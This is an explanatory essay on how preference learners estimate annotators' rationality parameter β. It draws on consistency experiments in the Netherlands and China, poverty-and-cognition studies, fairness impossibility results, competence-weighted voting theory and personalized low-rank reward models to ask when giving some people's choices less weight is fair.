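Economists have found modest differences between groups in how consistently people choose, though not in every population. These differences matter because a preference learner gives less influence to groups whose choices are noisier, even when its estimates of β are perfectly accurate. Suppose two groups want the same things, but members of the first pick the better option 95% of the time and members of the second 90%. A choice by someone in the second group then initially shifts the learned reward about three quarters as much as a choice by someone in the first.

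### Testing people against their own choices

The methods in the last two sections mostly judge people by their agreement with others. Economists can instead check whether a person's choices contradict each other. Someone who picks one bundle of goods when another would have cost less shows that they prefer the first, and a later choice that shows the opposite is a contradiction. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some stable set of preferences, in which more is better, could explain all of them. Those preferences don't have to match anyone else's, so people with unusual tastes can get a perfect score.

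In a typical experiment, participants split a budget between a blue account and a red account. The computer then picks one account at random and pays out the points in it. Suppose a participant has 100 tokens to spend in each of two rounds.

| Round | Price of a blue point | Price of a red point | Choice | Cost of this choice | Cost of the other round's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 blue, 40 red | 100 | 80 |
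| 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 blue, 20 red | 100 | 80 |

No stable preferences can explain both decisions, because in each round the participant could have made the other round's choice and still had 20 tokens left to spend on extra points.

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. It is the largest fraction to which every budget can be cut so that no contradiction remains. In the example, a participant with budgets of 80 tokens could only just have afforded the rejected bundle, so neither choice would show a strict preference, and the index is 0.80. A person who never contradicts themselves scores 1.

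The index is not an error rate, since one large contradiction can lower it a lot while many small ones may barely move it. No formula converts it into β. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) questions its use for ranking people by rationality, partly because researchers never make clear what loss of welfare it measures. The loss cannot be in utility, because no utility function fits an inconsistent person's choices. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) replies that the index has a clear meaning as a degree of wasted spending. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) still describes it as the standard measure.

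A high score does not prove that someone chose carefully, either. A participant who puts everything in the red account every round scores 1, even though red points are sometimes far more expensive than blue ones. Some researchers also use a stricter measure that counts putting fewer points in the cheaper account as a mistake. Both accounts are equally likely to pay out, so swapping the two amounts would give the same chances for less money. The participant in the example makes this mistake in both rounds.

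### Differences between groups in the Netherlands

The best-known comparison of groups is *Who Is (More) Rational?* by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014). They gave this task to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households. Each participant made 25 choices by moving a pointer along a line on the screen, and received real money for one of them.

The average index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for the random choosers that Choi and colleagues simulated. About 23% of the real participants never contradicted themselves. The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points, adjusted for the other characteristics.

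| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap in the index | Gap on the stricter measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income of €5,000 or more a month | Under €2,500 | 3.3 | 1.7 (not significant) |
| High education | Low education | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Men | Women | 2.4 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Under 35 | 65 and over | 5.1 | 8.1 |

These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals. Judging by the paper's estimates for household wealth, the standard deviation of the index was about 13 points. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the low-income group would score higher than one from the high-income group about 43% of the time. All the demographic characteristics together explained only about 7% of the variation in scores.

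The true age gap may be larger than the table shows. Another 190 people started the experiment and quit, and 46% of them were 65 or over, compared with 20% of those who finished. If they quit because they found the task hard, the remaining older participants were unusually good at it. But a statistical correction for who took part hardly changed the results.

Choi and colleagues argue that the index reflects a general ability to make good decisions. A person who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth than people with similar income, education and family structure. But the index agreed poorly with an earlier experiment's estimate of how often each panel member chose at random instead of following their preferences. That estimate is closer to what β is supposed to capture. Among the 624 people who took part in both experiments, the correlation was only 0.178,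 so a system that weighted people by one measure would favor quite different individuals than if it used the other.

### A similar experiment in China

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) did not find the Dutch gaps in a similar experiment with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, reported in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* Each participant made 22 choices, picking from 11 possible splits each time instead of any point on a line. The average index was 0.941, and it did not differ significantly by gender, income, education or age.

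The estimated difference between men and women was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so a gap as large as the Dutch one is unlikely in this population. The oldest group scored 1.4 points higher than the youngest, give or take 3.3 points, whereas in the Netherlands the oldest group had scored 5.1 points lower.

The two experiments differ in more than the country. The Chinese participants had bought meat and vegetables from the same chain every month for two years, so the sample may favor people with settled habits. Their scores were also closer to the maximum, which left less room for differences between groups. Even so, the results count against treating the Dutch differences as fixed traits of women, older people or people with low incomes.

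### Does a shortage of money make choices noisier?

If people with low incomes choose less consistently, the cause could be their circumstances rather than a lasting lack of ability. *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) proposed that money worries use up attention needed for other tasks. Shoppers at a New Jersey mall imagined financial problems, such as a car repair costing either $150 or $1,500, and then took tests of reasoning and self-control. Poorer and richer shoppers did about equally well after imagining the cheap repair, but the poorer shoppers did much worse after imagining the expensive one. The effects were about 0.9 standard deviations, or roughly 13 IQ points by the paper's estimate.

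Mani and colleagues also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in India, who receive most of their income once a year. On average, they solved 4.35 of 10 reasoning puzzles before the harvest, when they were short of money, and 5.45 after it. A comparison group that first took the test after the harvest did about as well, so practice does not explain the improvement.

In the blog post *Replicating scarcity*, Collins calls the 13-point figure implausibly large and describes hearing for years about failed replications that nobody published. Neither study measured how consistently people choose, and cognitive test scores are only a rough guide to that. Among 467 of the Dutch participants, the correlation between Afriat's index and a short test of reflective thinking was 0.19.

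In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) tested whether people choose less consistently before payday. They recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less and randomly assigned them to take a survey shortly before or after payday. In the second of two studies, the typical participant surveyed before payday had spent a third less in the previous week than the typical participant surveyed after. In that study, 1,119 participants did the same budget task as the Dutch panel. The before-payday and after-payday groups both averaged 0.85 on the consistency index, and the standard error of the difference was 0.9 points. This rules out a drop of more than about two points before payday, and the Dutch income gap is larger than that.

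The cognitive results also conflicted with those from India. Both research teams used a task in which people see a row of identical digits, such as 555, and must say how many digits there are, not which digit it is. The Indian farmers' response times before the harvest differed from those after it by 1.12 standard deviations, while the Americans' response times before and after payday differed by 0.004.

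One possible reason is timing. In *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, who had also studied the farmers, argue that the mental load from money worries grows as payday approaches. The typical before-payday participant in the American budget task answered about six days before payday, perhaps too early for the full effect. But Carvalho and colleagues found no cognitive decline in the other American study either, and there the typical before-payday participant began 2.4 days before payday. Their experiments cannot show what years of poverty do, since participants knew that more money would arrive within days.

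People might also make the same errors whatever their income. In *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2023) measured ten biases in nearly 5,000 people from 27 countries. They focused on 1,458 people who either had low incomes or had grown up in disadvantaged households and later done well, and concluded that people with low incomes are not uniquely prone to the biases behind bad financial decisions. This is only indirect evidence about β, which describes random error, not bias. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a low income indicates poor judgment of options.

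### Noise that comes from the task

Some inconsistency arises because a task suits some people better than others. The Dutch participants had to place a pointer with a mouse, and Choi and colleagues treated choices within one point of each other as identical to allow for small slips. Someone with a hand tremor could miss by more than a point and appear to contradict themselves.

Comparing two chatbot answers takes only one click, but a slip reverses the choice. Suppose a person with a motor impairment prefers the better answer 95% of the time but presses the wrong button on 10% of questions. Their recorded choices then match the better answer 86% of the time. If the reward gap is always 1, their fitted β falls from 2.94 to 1.82. An equally careful person with no motor impairment would get the same β if they disagreed with the majority on a tenth of the questions. A larger button or a chance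 to undo the choice could restore the first person's influence without any change in their judgment. The Dutch experiment had such a safeguard, since participants had to confirm each choice and could cancel it.

Reading in a second language could also cause errors, especially when the answers are long or technical. An annotator who wants accuracy as much as anyone else may miss a false statement in an answer and choose that answer. The budget experiments provide little evidence about this, because participants work mainly with a graph once they have read the instructions, and the Dutch panel covered only Dutch speakers. The published comparisons also don't isolate the effect of having a disability, although a fifth of the low-income Americans reported one.

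Practice can matter more than fatigue in a short session. Chen and colleagues split each person's 22 choices into halves and found an average index of 0.967 in the first half and 0.981 in the second. Both figures are above the overall average of 0.941 because fewer choices leave fewer chances for contradictions. An annotator who compares long answers for hours may tire in a way these participants did not. But the improvement suggests that a β estimated from someone's first few answers could penalize people who are new to the interface, and would keep penalizing them after they had learned it if the system never updated the estimate.

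The setting may matter as much as the group. In an earlier laboratory version of the budget task, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954, about 7 points above the Dutch panel, even though they made twice as many choices. This difference is larger than any of the Dutch demographic gaps, but the people, the laboratory and the equipment all differed, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

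### From budgets to chatbot answers

Even for the same person, consistency in one kind of decision is a poor guide to consistency in another. Chen and colleagues compared participants' consistency scores in the experiment with scores based on two years of their meat and vegetable purchases, and found no correlation. A statistical test that separates roughly consistent people from random choosers classed 77% of participants as consistent in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. Those who passed the test in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass it in the supermarket.

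Part of the explanation is that purchases measure consistency poorly. Supermarket scores from one two-year period correlated only 0.11 to 0.19 with scores from another. A measure this unstable could not correlate much above 0.4 with anything else, even if consistency were a general trait. Some apparent contradictions were also changes in taste. Shoppers bought relatively more vegetables in spring, which a test that assumes stable preferences treats as inconsistency. The same problem could affect an annotator who wants short answers on a busy day and detailed ones on another.

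Scores agreed better when the tasks were similar. Chen and colleagues gave 302 other customers three budget tasks: taking risks, sharing money with a stranger, and buying ham and tomatoes. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41, so a person's rank on one task accounted for at most about 17% of the variation in ranks on another. Even this may overstate how far good judgment carries over, because a simple habit, such as choosing near the middle of the range, can make someone look consistent on more than one task. People who tended to do this in the risk task were more than twice as likely as others to do it in the sharing task.

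Unlike all of these tasks, comparing chatbot answers involves no prices, so the closest equivalent of a GARP violation is a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Finding one requires the same person to compare all three pairs, and even someone who picks at random produces a cycle only a quarter of the time. The choices that researchers derived from PRISM's chatbot ratings can never form a cycle, because if A is rated above B and B above C, then A must also be rated above C.

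The available estimates disagree about which groups are noisier. In the Dutch experiment, people aged 50 to 64 scored about 5 points lower than people under 35, while the model fitted to PRISM gave its highest published coefficient to people aged 55 to 64. True differences in noise may exist in both settings, but neither result supports giving an age group a lower β in a new task. To justify that, researchers would have to measure consistency on the new task, using its interface and kinds of answers.

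## When is it unfair to give some people's choices less weight?

Giving someone's choices less weight is easiest to defend when everyone wants the same thing and that person really does make more mistakes. When people want different things, it is hardest to defend because it gives that person less say over what the system does. Many cases fall in between, and whether they are fair depends on the standard of fairness used, since reasonable standards conflict when groups differ.

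### Four standards and how they conflict

Four standards are especially relevant to preference learners:

- Equal weight: each person's choices affect the learned reward as much as anyone else's.
- Equal prediction: the reward model predicts the choices of each group equally well.
- Equally accurate β: the estimates of β are as close to the true values for one group as for another.
- Equal benefit: the finished system gives the members of each group what they want equally often.

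Most systems count choices, not people, so someone who answers 300 questions has ten times the influence of someone who answers 30. *Whose Preferences?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, gives the example of a system trained on reviews of scientific papers. Counting reviews favors the people who write the most, who tend to be senior researchers and native English speakers. Averaging each person's reviews before combining them across people would remove this advantage but make the overall estimate less precise.

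Two of the earlier examples show how the standards conflict. In one, two groups, equally large here, want the same things but pick the better option 95% and 90% of the time. In the other, everyone is equally careful, but a minority of 30% disagrees with the majority on a quarter of the questions. All reward gaps equal 1, and the finished system always provides the option with the higher learned reward. The first figure in each cell is for the more consistent group or the majority.

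| Case | β in use | Relative weight of a choice | Choices predicted | Error in β | How often people get what they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wishes, unequal noise | True values | 1 and 0.75 | 95% and 90% | None | 100% and 100% |
| Same wishes, unequal noise | One value for all | 1 and 1 | 95% and 90% | −0.4 and +0.3 | 100% and 100% |
| Different wishes, equal noise | True values | 1 and 1 | 95% and 72.5% | None | 100% and 75% |
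| Different wishes, equal noise | Fitted to the majority's reward | 1 and 0.33 | 95% and 72.5% | 0 and −2.0 | 100% and 75% |

When one group's choices are noisier, a system that weights choices by β cannot both estimate β accurately and weight the groups equally. Even with a perfect reward model, it would predict the noisier group's choices less accurately, because random mistakes are unpredictable. It could make its predictions equally accurate for both groups only by predicting the more careful group's choices less accurately than it can.

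When people want different things, the minority gets less of what it wants even if the weights are equal and the βs are accurate. To equalize the benefit, a system with a single reward would have to let each side win half of the disputed questions. Everyone would then get what they want 87.5% of the time, down from an average of 92.5% across all users. *Whose Preferences?* describes this as a conflict between process fairness, which applies the same rules to everyone, and outcome fairness, which aims for equitable results.

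In the last row, the minority's low β does not change what users receive, because the majority would have outvoted the minority anyway. A low β matters when the majority is split, because the minority's choices can then decide the outcome. Suppose 60% of the majority prefer A, while the other 40% and the entire minority prefer B. B then has 58% support and wins under equal weights. If each minority member counts a third as much as a majority member, A wins by 42 to 38.

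### What the impossibility results rule out

The best-known proofs that fairness standards conflict grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

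Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both sides could be right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If high-risk ratings are equally trustworthy for two groups with different rates, the groups cannot have equal rates of both kinds of error. Chouldechova's equation also applies to a filter that removes careless annotators:

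share of careful people removed = (careless ÷ careful) × (wrong removals ÷ right removals) × share of careless people caught

Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another are careless. In both groups, the filter removes 60% of the careless people, and 60% of the people it removes are careless. The filter therefore removes 10% of the careful people in the first group but only 4.4% of those in the second. Careful people in the first group are more than twice as likely to be removed because more members of their group are careless.

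Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, about 30% have the property being predicted. The second requires that people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who lack it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the property is equally common in both groups. All three can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the property is nearly equally common in both groups.

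For annotators, the theorem implies that if carelessness is more common in one group, calibrated carelessness scores must differ on average between the two groups' careful members, their careless members, or both. No algorithm can remove this conflict between calibration and equal treatment while any uncertainty about individuals remains.

But the theorem does not justify every gap in β. If a minority chooses as carefully as the majority but receives a low β because its tastes differ, the estimate is wrong. Calling the gap an unavoidable trade-off would assume that the groups differ in noise, which is the point in dispute.

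### A biased stand-in for care

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programs that offer extra care. The programs aimed to help the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted medical costs, so its score could be accurate about costs and still be biased about needs.

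The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs the following year averaged $5,147 and white patients' $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic enrollment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score, the Black share of those automatically enrolled rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

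Agreement with a shared reward can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example, a β of 0.97 correctly predicted how often a careful minority member and a careless majority member would each pick the majority's favorite. Checking only how well β predicts agreement would not reveal that just one of them was careless.

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they had medical records as well as costs. They also trained new versions of the algorithm on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions, although the predictions were highly correlated. If the same holds for reliability scores, two scores that rank most annotators alike could still rank a minority group very differently.

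In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) trace many such harms to a mismatch between a construct, which is what people want to measure, and how they measure it. They recommend checking measurements for reliability, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results, and validity, meaning that the measurements capture the construct and have acceptable consequences. One New York teacher's effectiveness scores failed the reliability check, going from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next.

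If β is meant to measure care but is estimated from agreement with a shared reward, it can be reliable without being valid. The minority member would receive about 0.97 every time the researchers repeated the study. In one of Jacobs and Wallach's tests of validity, researchers check whether a measure also picks up something it shouldn't, which here would be unusual taste. In another, they check whether it agrees with established measures of the same construct. The Dutch measures of consistent choice correlated at only 0.178, so researchers do not yet have an obvious standard for checking β.

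Later work extends this approach to newer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that judge other models' answers, and links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. This distinction matters for Horter and colleagues' method, which uses such a judge to set β. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) focuses on how researchers define unfairness before they measure it. Jacobs and Wallach had argued that the COMPAS dispute was really about this definition, since the two sides held different values and expressed them as different formulas. The four standards above also express different values, so measuring them more precisely will not show which should take priority.

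### Fairness checks on noisy choices

Equal prediction may look like the most practical standard, since a developer can check it using recorded choices alone. But if one group's recorded choices contain more slips, this check can itself mislead. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, proved that a system can look equally accurate for two groups on noisy labels while treating them unequally by the true ones. When both error rates match on the noisy labels, the real gap is

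gap in true approval rates = (approval of answers marked good − approval of answers marked bad) × difference in slip rates

Suppose that, for each of two groups, a model approves 80% of the answers the group marked as good and 20% of those it marked as bad. If one group mistakenly marks 5% of the answers it likes as bad and the other does so for 15%, the model approves 77% of the answers the first group likes but only 71% of those the second group likes.

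Enforcing equality on noisy labels can also hurt people whose labels were accurate. Wang and colleagues took Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, and flipped 30% of the women's labels at random. They then trained one classifier normally and another that had to correctly identify the same share of recorded positive cases among women as among men. The second classifier was less accurate for women (88.3%, down from 91.6%) and for men (73.0%, down from 80.4%), although the men's labels were intact.

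The proposed remedy is to estimate each group's error rates and adjust both the training objective and the fairness check to account for them. This assumes that each answer has a true label, which people sometimes record wrongly by mistake. If members of a minority marked an answer as bad because they disliked it, "correcting" the label would erase an accurate record of their preference.

### The argument for weighting by competence

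The case for unequal weights has a long history in the theory of voting. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied how a group should choose between two options when its members have "identical objectives" but different abilities. As a fairness argument, it has five premises:

1. The members share a goal, so one option is better for all of them.
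2. The group knows each member's probability p of picking that option.
3. The members decide independently.
4. Before anyone votes, the two options are equally likely to be the better one, and both possible mistakes are equally bad.
5. The group should use whichever rule picks the better option most often.

The first four appear in a later article by the same economists, *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. The fifth is a moral premise that turns a mathematical result into a reason for giving some people less influence.

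Under these premises, if A is the better option, the probability of the observed votes is the product of p for everyone who chose A and 1 − p for everyone who chose B. If B is better, p and 1 − p are swapped. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that A is better, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The best rule is therefore to weight each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), as Dawid and Skene's method does.

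Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, illustrate the rule with five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time because it follows the best two when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't, so even the less competent members improve the decision.

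Suppose seven annotators vote on whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. Two of them are right 90% of the time and say yes, while five are right 70% of the time and say no. Their weights add up to 4.39 for yes and 4.24 for no, so the two outvote the five and have a 54% chance of being right. The five have little reason to complain, since they want the correct dose too.

On a question of taste, the same votes can support the opposite decision. Suppose the seven vote on whether the chatbot should open with a joke, and p is now the probability that a person picks the option they prefer. If each person was equally likely beforehand to want either option, the two who voted for jokes each have a 90% chance of wanting them, and the five who voted against each have a 30% chance. On average, 3.3 of the seven want jokes and 3.7 do not, so leaving jokes out would please more people, even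 though weighting the votes by log-odds would still favor including them.

Noise still matters on questions of taste. In this example, the rule that pleases the most people gives each person a weight of 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for the two and 0.4 for the five. The five get less weight because there is more uncertainty about what they want, and more answers from them would raise their weight. If everyone's wishes were known for certain, each person would count equally.

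The second premise also becomes harder to satisfy, because questions of taste have no correct answers. Shapley and Grofman suggest that in such cases "correct" can mean whatever an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. This makes the theorem usable, but it also equates competence with agreement with the majority. Fitting β to a shared reward has much the same effect, but leaves that definition unstated.

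Members of a group who share an outlook may also violate the third premise. Shapley and Grofman describe nine voters in three districts whose votes depend on each other within a district. With an average competence of 60%, a simple majority vote is right 88.6% of the time. Taking a majority within each district and then a majority of the districts gives the right answer 90.5% of the time. Log-odds weights based on individual competence would count all nine voters equally and miss this improvement.

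*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* offers a way to decide when annotators' competence should count. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. For facts such as a medicine's dose, they provide evidence, so expertise matters. For political controversies, the paper recommends treating them as representatives. It regards agreement between annotators as the wrong test of their work in these cases, because an annotator who represents a minority is doing the job properly when they disagree.

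The paper would let designers settle some questions of taste without an equal vote, such as whether their chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT fits this description, since the researchers openly said that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. The paper objects when a company keeps this control but presents the result as the judgment of experts or of the public.

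### Would rule by the competent have the same problem?

Political philosophers have debated a similar proposal called epistocracy, which gives more political power to people with more knowledge. In the 19th century, John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated. David Estlund grants for the sake of argument that education makes people better voters, but holds that it doesn't follow that they should get extra votes. Educated people may also be more likely to share features that distort their judgment, such as biases that come with their class or race, and these could cancel the benefit of their education. Philosophers call this the demographic objection.

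Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalize the demographic objection into a problem of selection bias, which can arise whenever a procedure picks voters by their observed competence. For instance, annotators who are good at detecting factual errors may tend to be native speakers, who may be worse at noticing that an answer is too idiomatic for a learner to follow. Giving more weight to annotators who are good at detecting errors would then reduce the influence of the people best placed to notice overly idiomatic answers.

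A second version of the objection is that epistocracy would help advantaged groups and harm disadvantaged ones. Jason Brennan replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection, and that it relies on doubtful empirical assumptions when applied to the others. He has elsewhere proposed a form in which everybody votes and takes a test of basic political knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had scored full marks, keeping each demographic group's share of the population the same.

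Brennan has also argued that people vote mainly for what they think is good for the country, so a group that loses votes does not necessarily lose protection for its interests. This argument partly applies to preference learners on factual questions, where other annotators can report the truth on everyone's behalf. It applies much less to questions of taste, because annotators who pick the answers they like are expressing their own wishes, and other people's choices are a good substitute only if those people want the same thing.

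### Disbelief, and the assumption of a rational self

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described testimonial injustice, which a person suffers when a listener believes them less than they deserve because of prejudice about their social identity. Her main example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury disbelieves an innocent Black man.

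A low β fits this description only in part. If it accurately reflects someone's mistakes, they receive no less credibility than they deserve. An honest modeling error can set β too low and so give someone too little credibility, but Fricker reserves the term for deficits caused by prejudice. The closest match is a system that lowers a person's β because of their religion and keeps it low however carefully they answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* cites Fricker for the related point that excluding a group from judgments about objective facts, such as which answers are harmful, can wrong its members as sources of knowledge.

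The concept also applies better to facts than to tastes. Someone who reports an error in an answer wants others to believe them, whereas someone who says they prefer short answers is asking the system to take their wish into account. Ignoring that wish is more like taking away a vote.

Another criticism concerns the idea of error itself. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize colleagues who treat inconsistent choices as a distorted view of consistent underlying preferences. On that approach, each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose wishes would show if psychological processes did not interfere. The three economists argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

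A person may take cake when a cafeteria displays cake at the front, and fruit when it displays fruit there. The person may have made no reasoning error either time and felt like eating whatever looked appealing. An economist who corrected for reasoning errors to learn which food the person really prefers would then not find a single ranking, because there may never have been one.

The criticism applies to the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes a fixed reward and has a parameter for how imperfectly behavior follows it. If an annotator has no fixed ranking of a blunt answer and a gentle one, their low β doesn't measure a defect that giving them less weight could correct. The criticism also applies to the standard of equal benefit, which assumes that each group has settled wishes for the system to satisfy.

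But some choices are mistakes on any view. A person who presses the wrong button, or picks an answer without noticing that it gives the wrong date, would usually agree that the choice was a mistake if someone pointed it out. The criticism is therefore compatible with correcting slips and misreadings, but it is a reason to doubt that every inconsistency should be treated as one.

### The harm of ignoring real mistakes

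Giving everyone the same β avoids ranking people, but it can harm those who make more mistakes, because the system treats their mistakes as preferences. Suppose people who read in a second language value accuracy at one unit of reward, as everyone else does. Because they miss some false statements, they pick the accurate answer only 70% of the time, while others pick it 95% of the time. A system that learns a separate reward for them but uses a β of 2.94 for everyone will infer that accuracy is worth only 0.29 units to them.

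Suppose they also value a lively style at 0.5 units and have no trouble judging it. The system will then give them a lively answer with a false statement instead of a plain, accurate one, which is the opposite of what they want. Using a β of 0.85 for their choices about accuracy would restore the value of accuracy to one unit. Here, a lower β gives more weight to their wish for accuracy.

Horter and colleagues cite 2021 work in which explicitly modeling structured irrationality improved a system's inferences, compared with assuming perfect rationality. The textbook chapter *Whose Preferences?* illustrates why behavior needs interpretation with two scientists, one who writes 800-word reviews and one who writes 400-word reviews. The first may be a professor with a light teaching load, and the second a postdoctoral researcher who works 60-hour weeks and writes reviews at midnight, so the longer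 reviews may not mean the first is twice as thorough.

As these examples show, β can be used to interpret a person's choices or to decide how much the person counts. A shared reward combines the two uses. A doctor may need to ask a confused patient more questions to find out what they want, but the patient's wishes do not matter less once the doctor knows them. The strongest reason for estimating β is that it prevents mistakes from being mistaken for wishes. When people want different things, this reason supports using β only to interpret their choices.

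### Does it matter if gender or religion is an input?

Leaving gender and religion out of the formula for β would not make it fair. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, and the rules in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem do not use group membership. Both can still treat groups unequally because the other information they use differs between groups. A β estimated only from how often someone agrees with the majority can likewise penalize a religious minority, even if no one's religion is recorded.

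If each person had the same weight in two systems, the systems would learn the same reward, even if only one of them used religion to estimate the weights. But systems that give a group the same average weight usually distribute it differently among the members. Suppose half of a group picks the better option 95% of the time and the other half picks it 85% of the time. Estimating β for each person gives 2.94 for the first half and 1.73 for the second. Estimating it from group membership alone gives everyone 2.20, so the more accurate half loses a quarter of its influence because the other half makes more mistakes.

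The formula that Liu and colleagues fitted to PRISM works in this second way. It has no term for the individual, so a careful person can do almost nothing to raise their estimate. This is the best reason to consider an explicit input worse. Discrimination law in many countries makes a similar distinction, and often treats the direct use of a protected trait more strictly than a neutral rule with unequal effects.

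Such inputs can help when someone has answered few questions, but only if the characteristics predict carelessness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' characteristics explained hardly any of the variation in inconsistency on PRISM, as on PluriHarms. They concluded that inconsistency depends on how a person interacts with a particular subject and is not a stable trait that observable characteristics can predict. Their score has the problems explained earlier, but the result weakens the case for demographic inputs.

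Using some characteristics to estimate β is more suspect than using others. Poor fluency could plausibly cause people to misread an answer, so a lower β for their choices about long texts may reflect real mistakes. Belonging to a religion seems much less likely to make someone click carelessly, but it could easily affect which answers about marriage or abortion they prefer. A negative coefficient for a religion is therefore more likely to reflect disagreement than noise.

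Removing data on gender and religion altogether would make Wang and colleagues' corrections harder to apply, because they require separate error rates for each group. A developer who does not know which annotators belong to a minority also cannot check whether estimates of their rationality are too low. Developers could keep gender and religion out of the formula but record them, with people's consent, for such checks. This would avoid judging individuals by their group while still showing how each group is treated.

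## Do personalized reward models and other designs avoid the problem?

Personalized reward models solve part of the problem. They give each person, or type of person, a separate scoring function, so a preference learner no longer has to treat disagreement with the majority as error. But a system that serves many people often has to settle on one answer, and differences in noise matter again when it combines the separate scores. People who supply little data may also get a personalized model that mostly reflects the majority's preferences.

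### How a low-rank reward model works

Few people answer enough questions to train a reward model from scratch. *LoRe* (2025) gets around this with low-rank reward modeling. The system learns a small set of scoring functions that everyone shares, called basis functions, and describes each person by how much weight they put on each one. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, builds on this method to keep AI systems up to date as people's values change. It works as follows:

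1. The system fits the basis functions and everyone's weights together, using the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 for every person.
2. When new people join, it keeps the basis functions fixed and fits only the newcomers' weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough.
3. To score an answer for someone, it multiplies each basis function's score by that person's weight and adds up the results.

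Suppose there are two basis functions, one measuring how detailed an answer is and the other how warm it is. (Learned basis functions rarely have such clear meanings.) Answer X scores 1 for detail and 0 for warmth, and answer Y scores 0 for detail and 1 for warmth.

| Person | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Preference | Picks their favorite | Length of weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
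| Ana | 0.8 | 0.3 | X by 0.5 | 62% | 0.85 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.1 | X by 0.5 | 62% | 0.61 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 2.5 | Y by 2.0 | 88% | 2.55 |

Cleo disagrees with the other two, but the system does not rate her as less consistent because of it. Given enough answers, the same would be true of the careful minority member in the earlier example, whose β fell from 2.94 to 0.97 under a shared reward.

Other personalized models describe people differently. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to turn a few of a person's comparisons into a probability distribution over hidden codes. The reward model takes a code and an answer as input. They report predictions 10–25% better than earlier methods on language tasks. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) learn one reward per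 group. Their algorithm assigns each person to the group whose reward best explains their choices, refits the rewards and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated people from two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

### The length of a weight vector acts as β

Doubling all of Ana's weights changes her predicted choices exactly as doubling her β would. So, as Freedman points out, when β is 1 for everyone, the length of a person's weight vector serves as the rationality parameter. The system still estimates this quantity for each person, even though it has no separate β for each of them.

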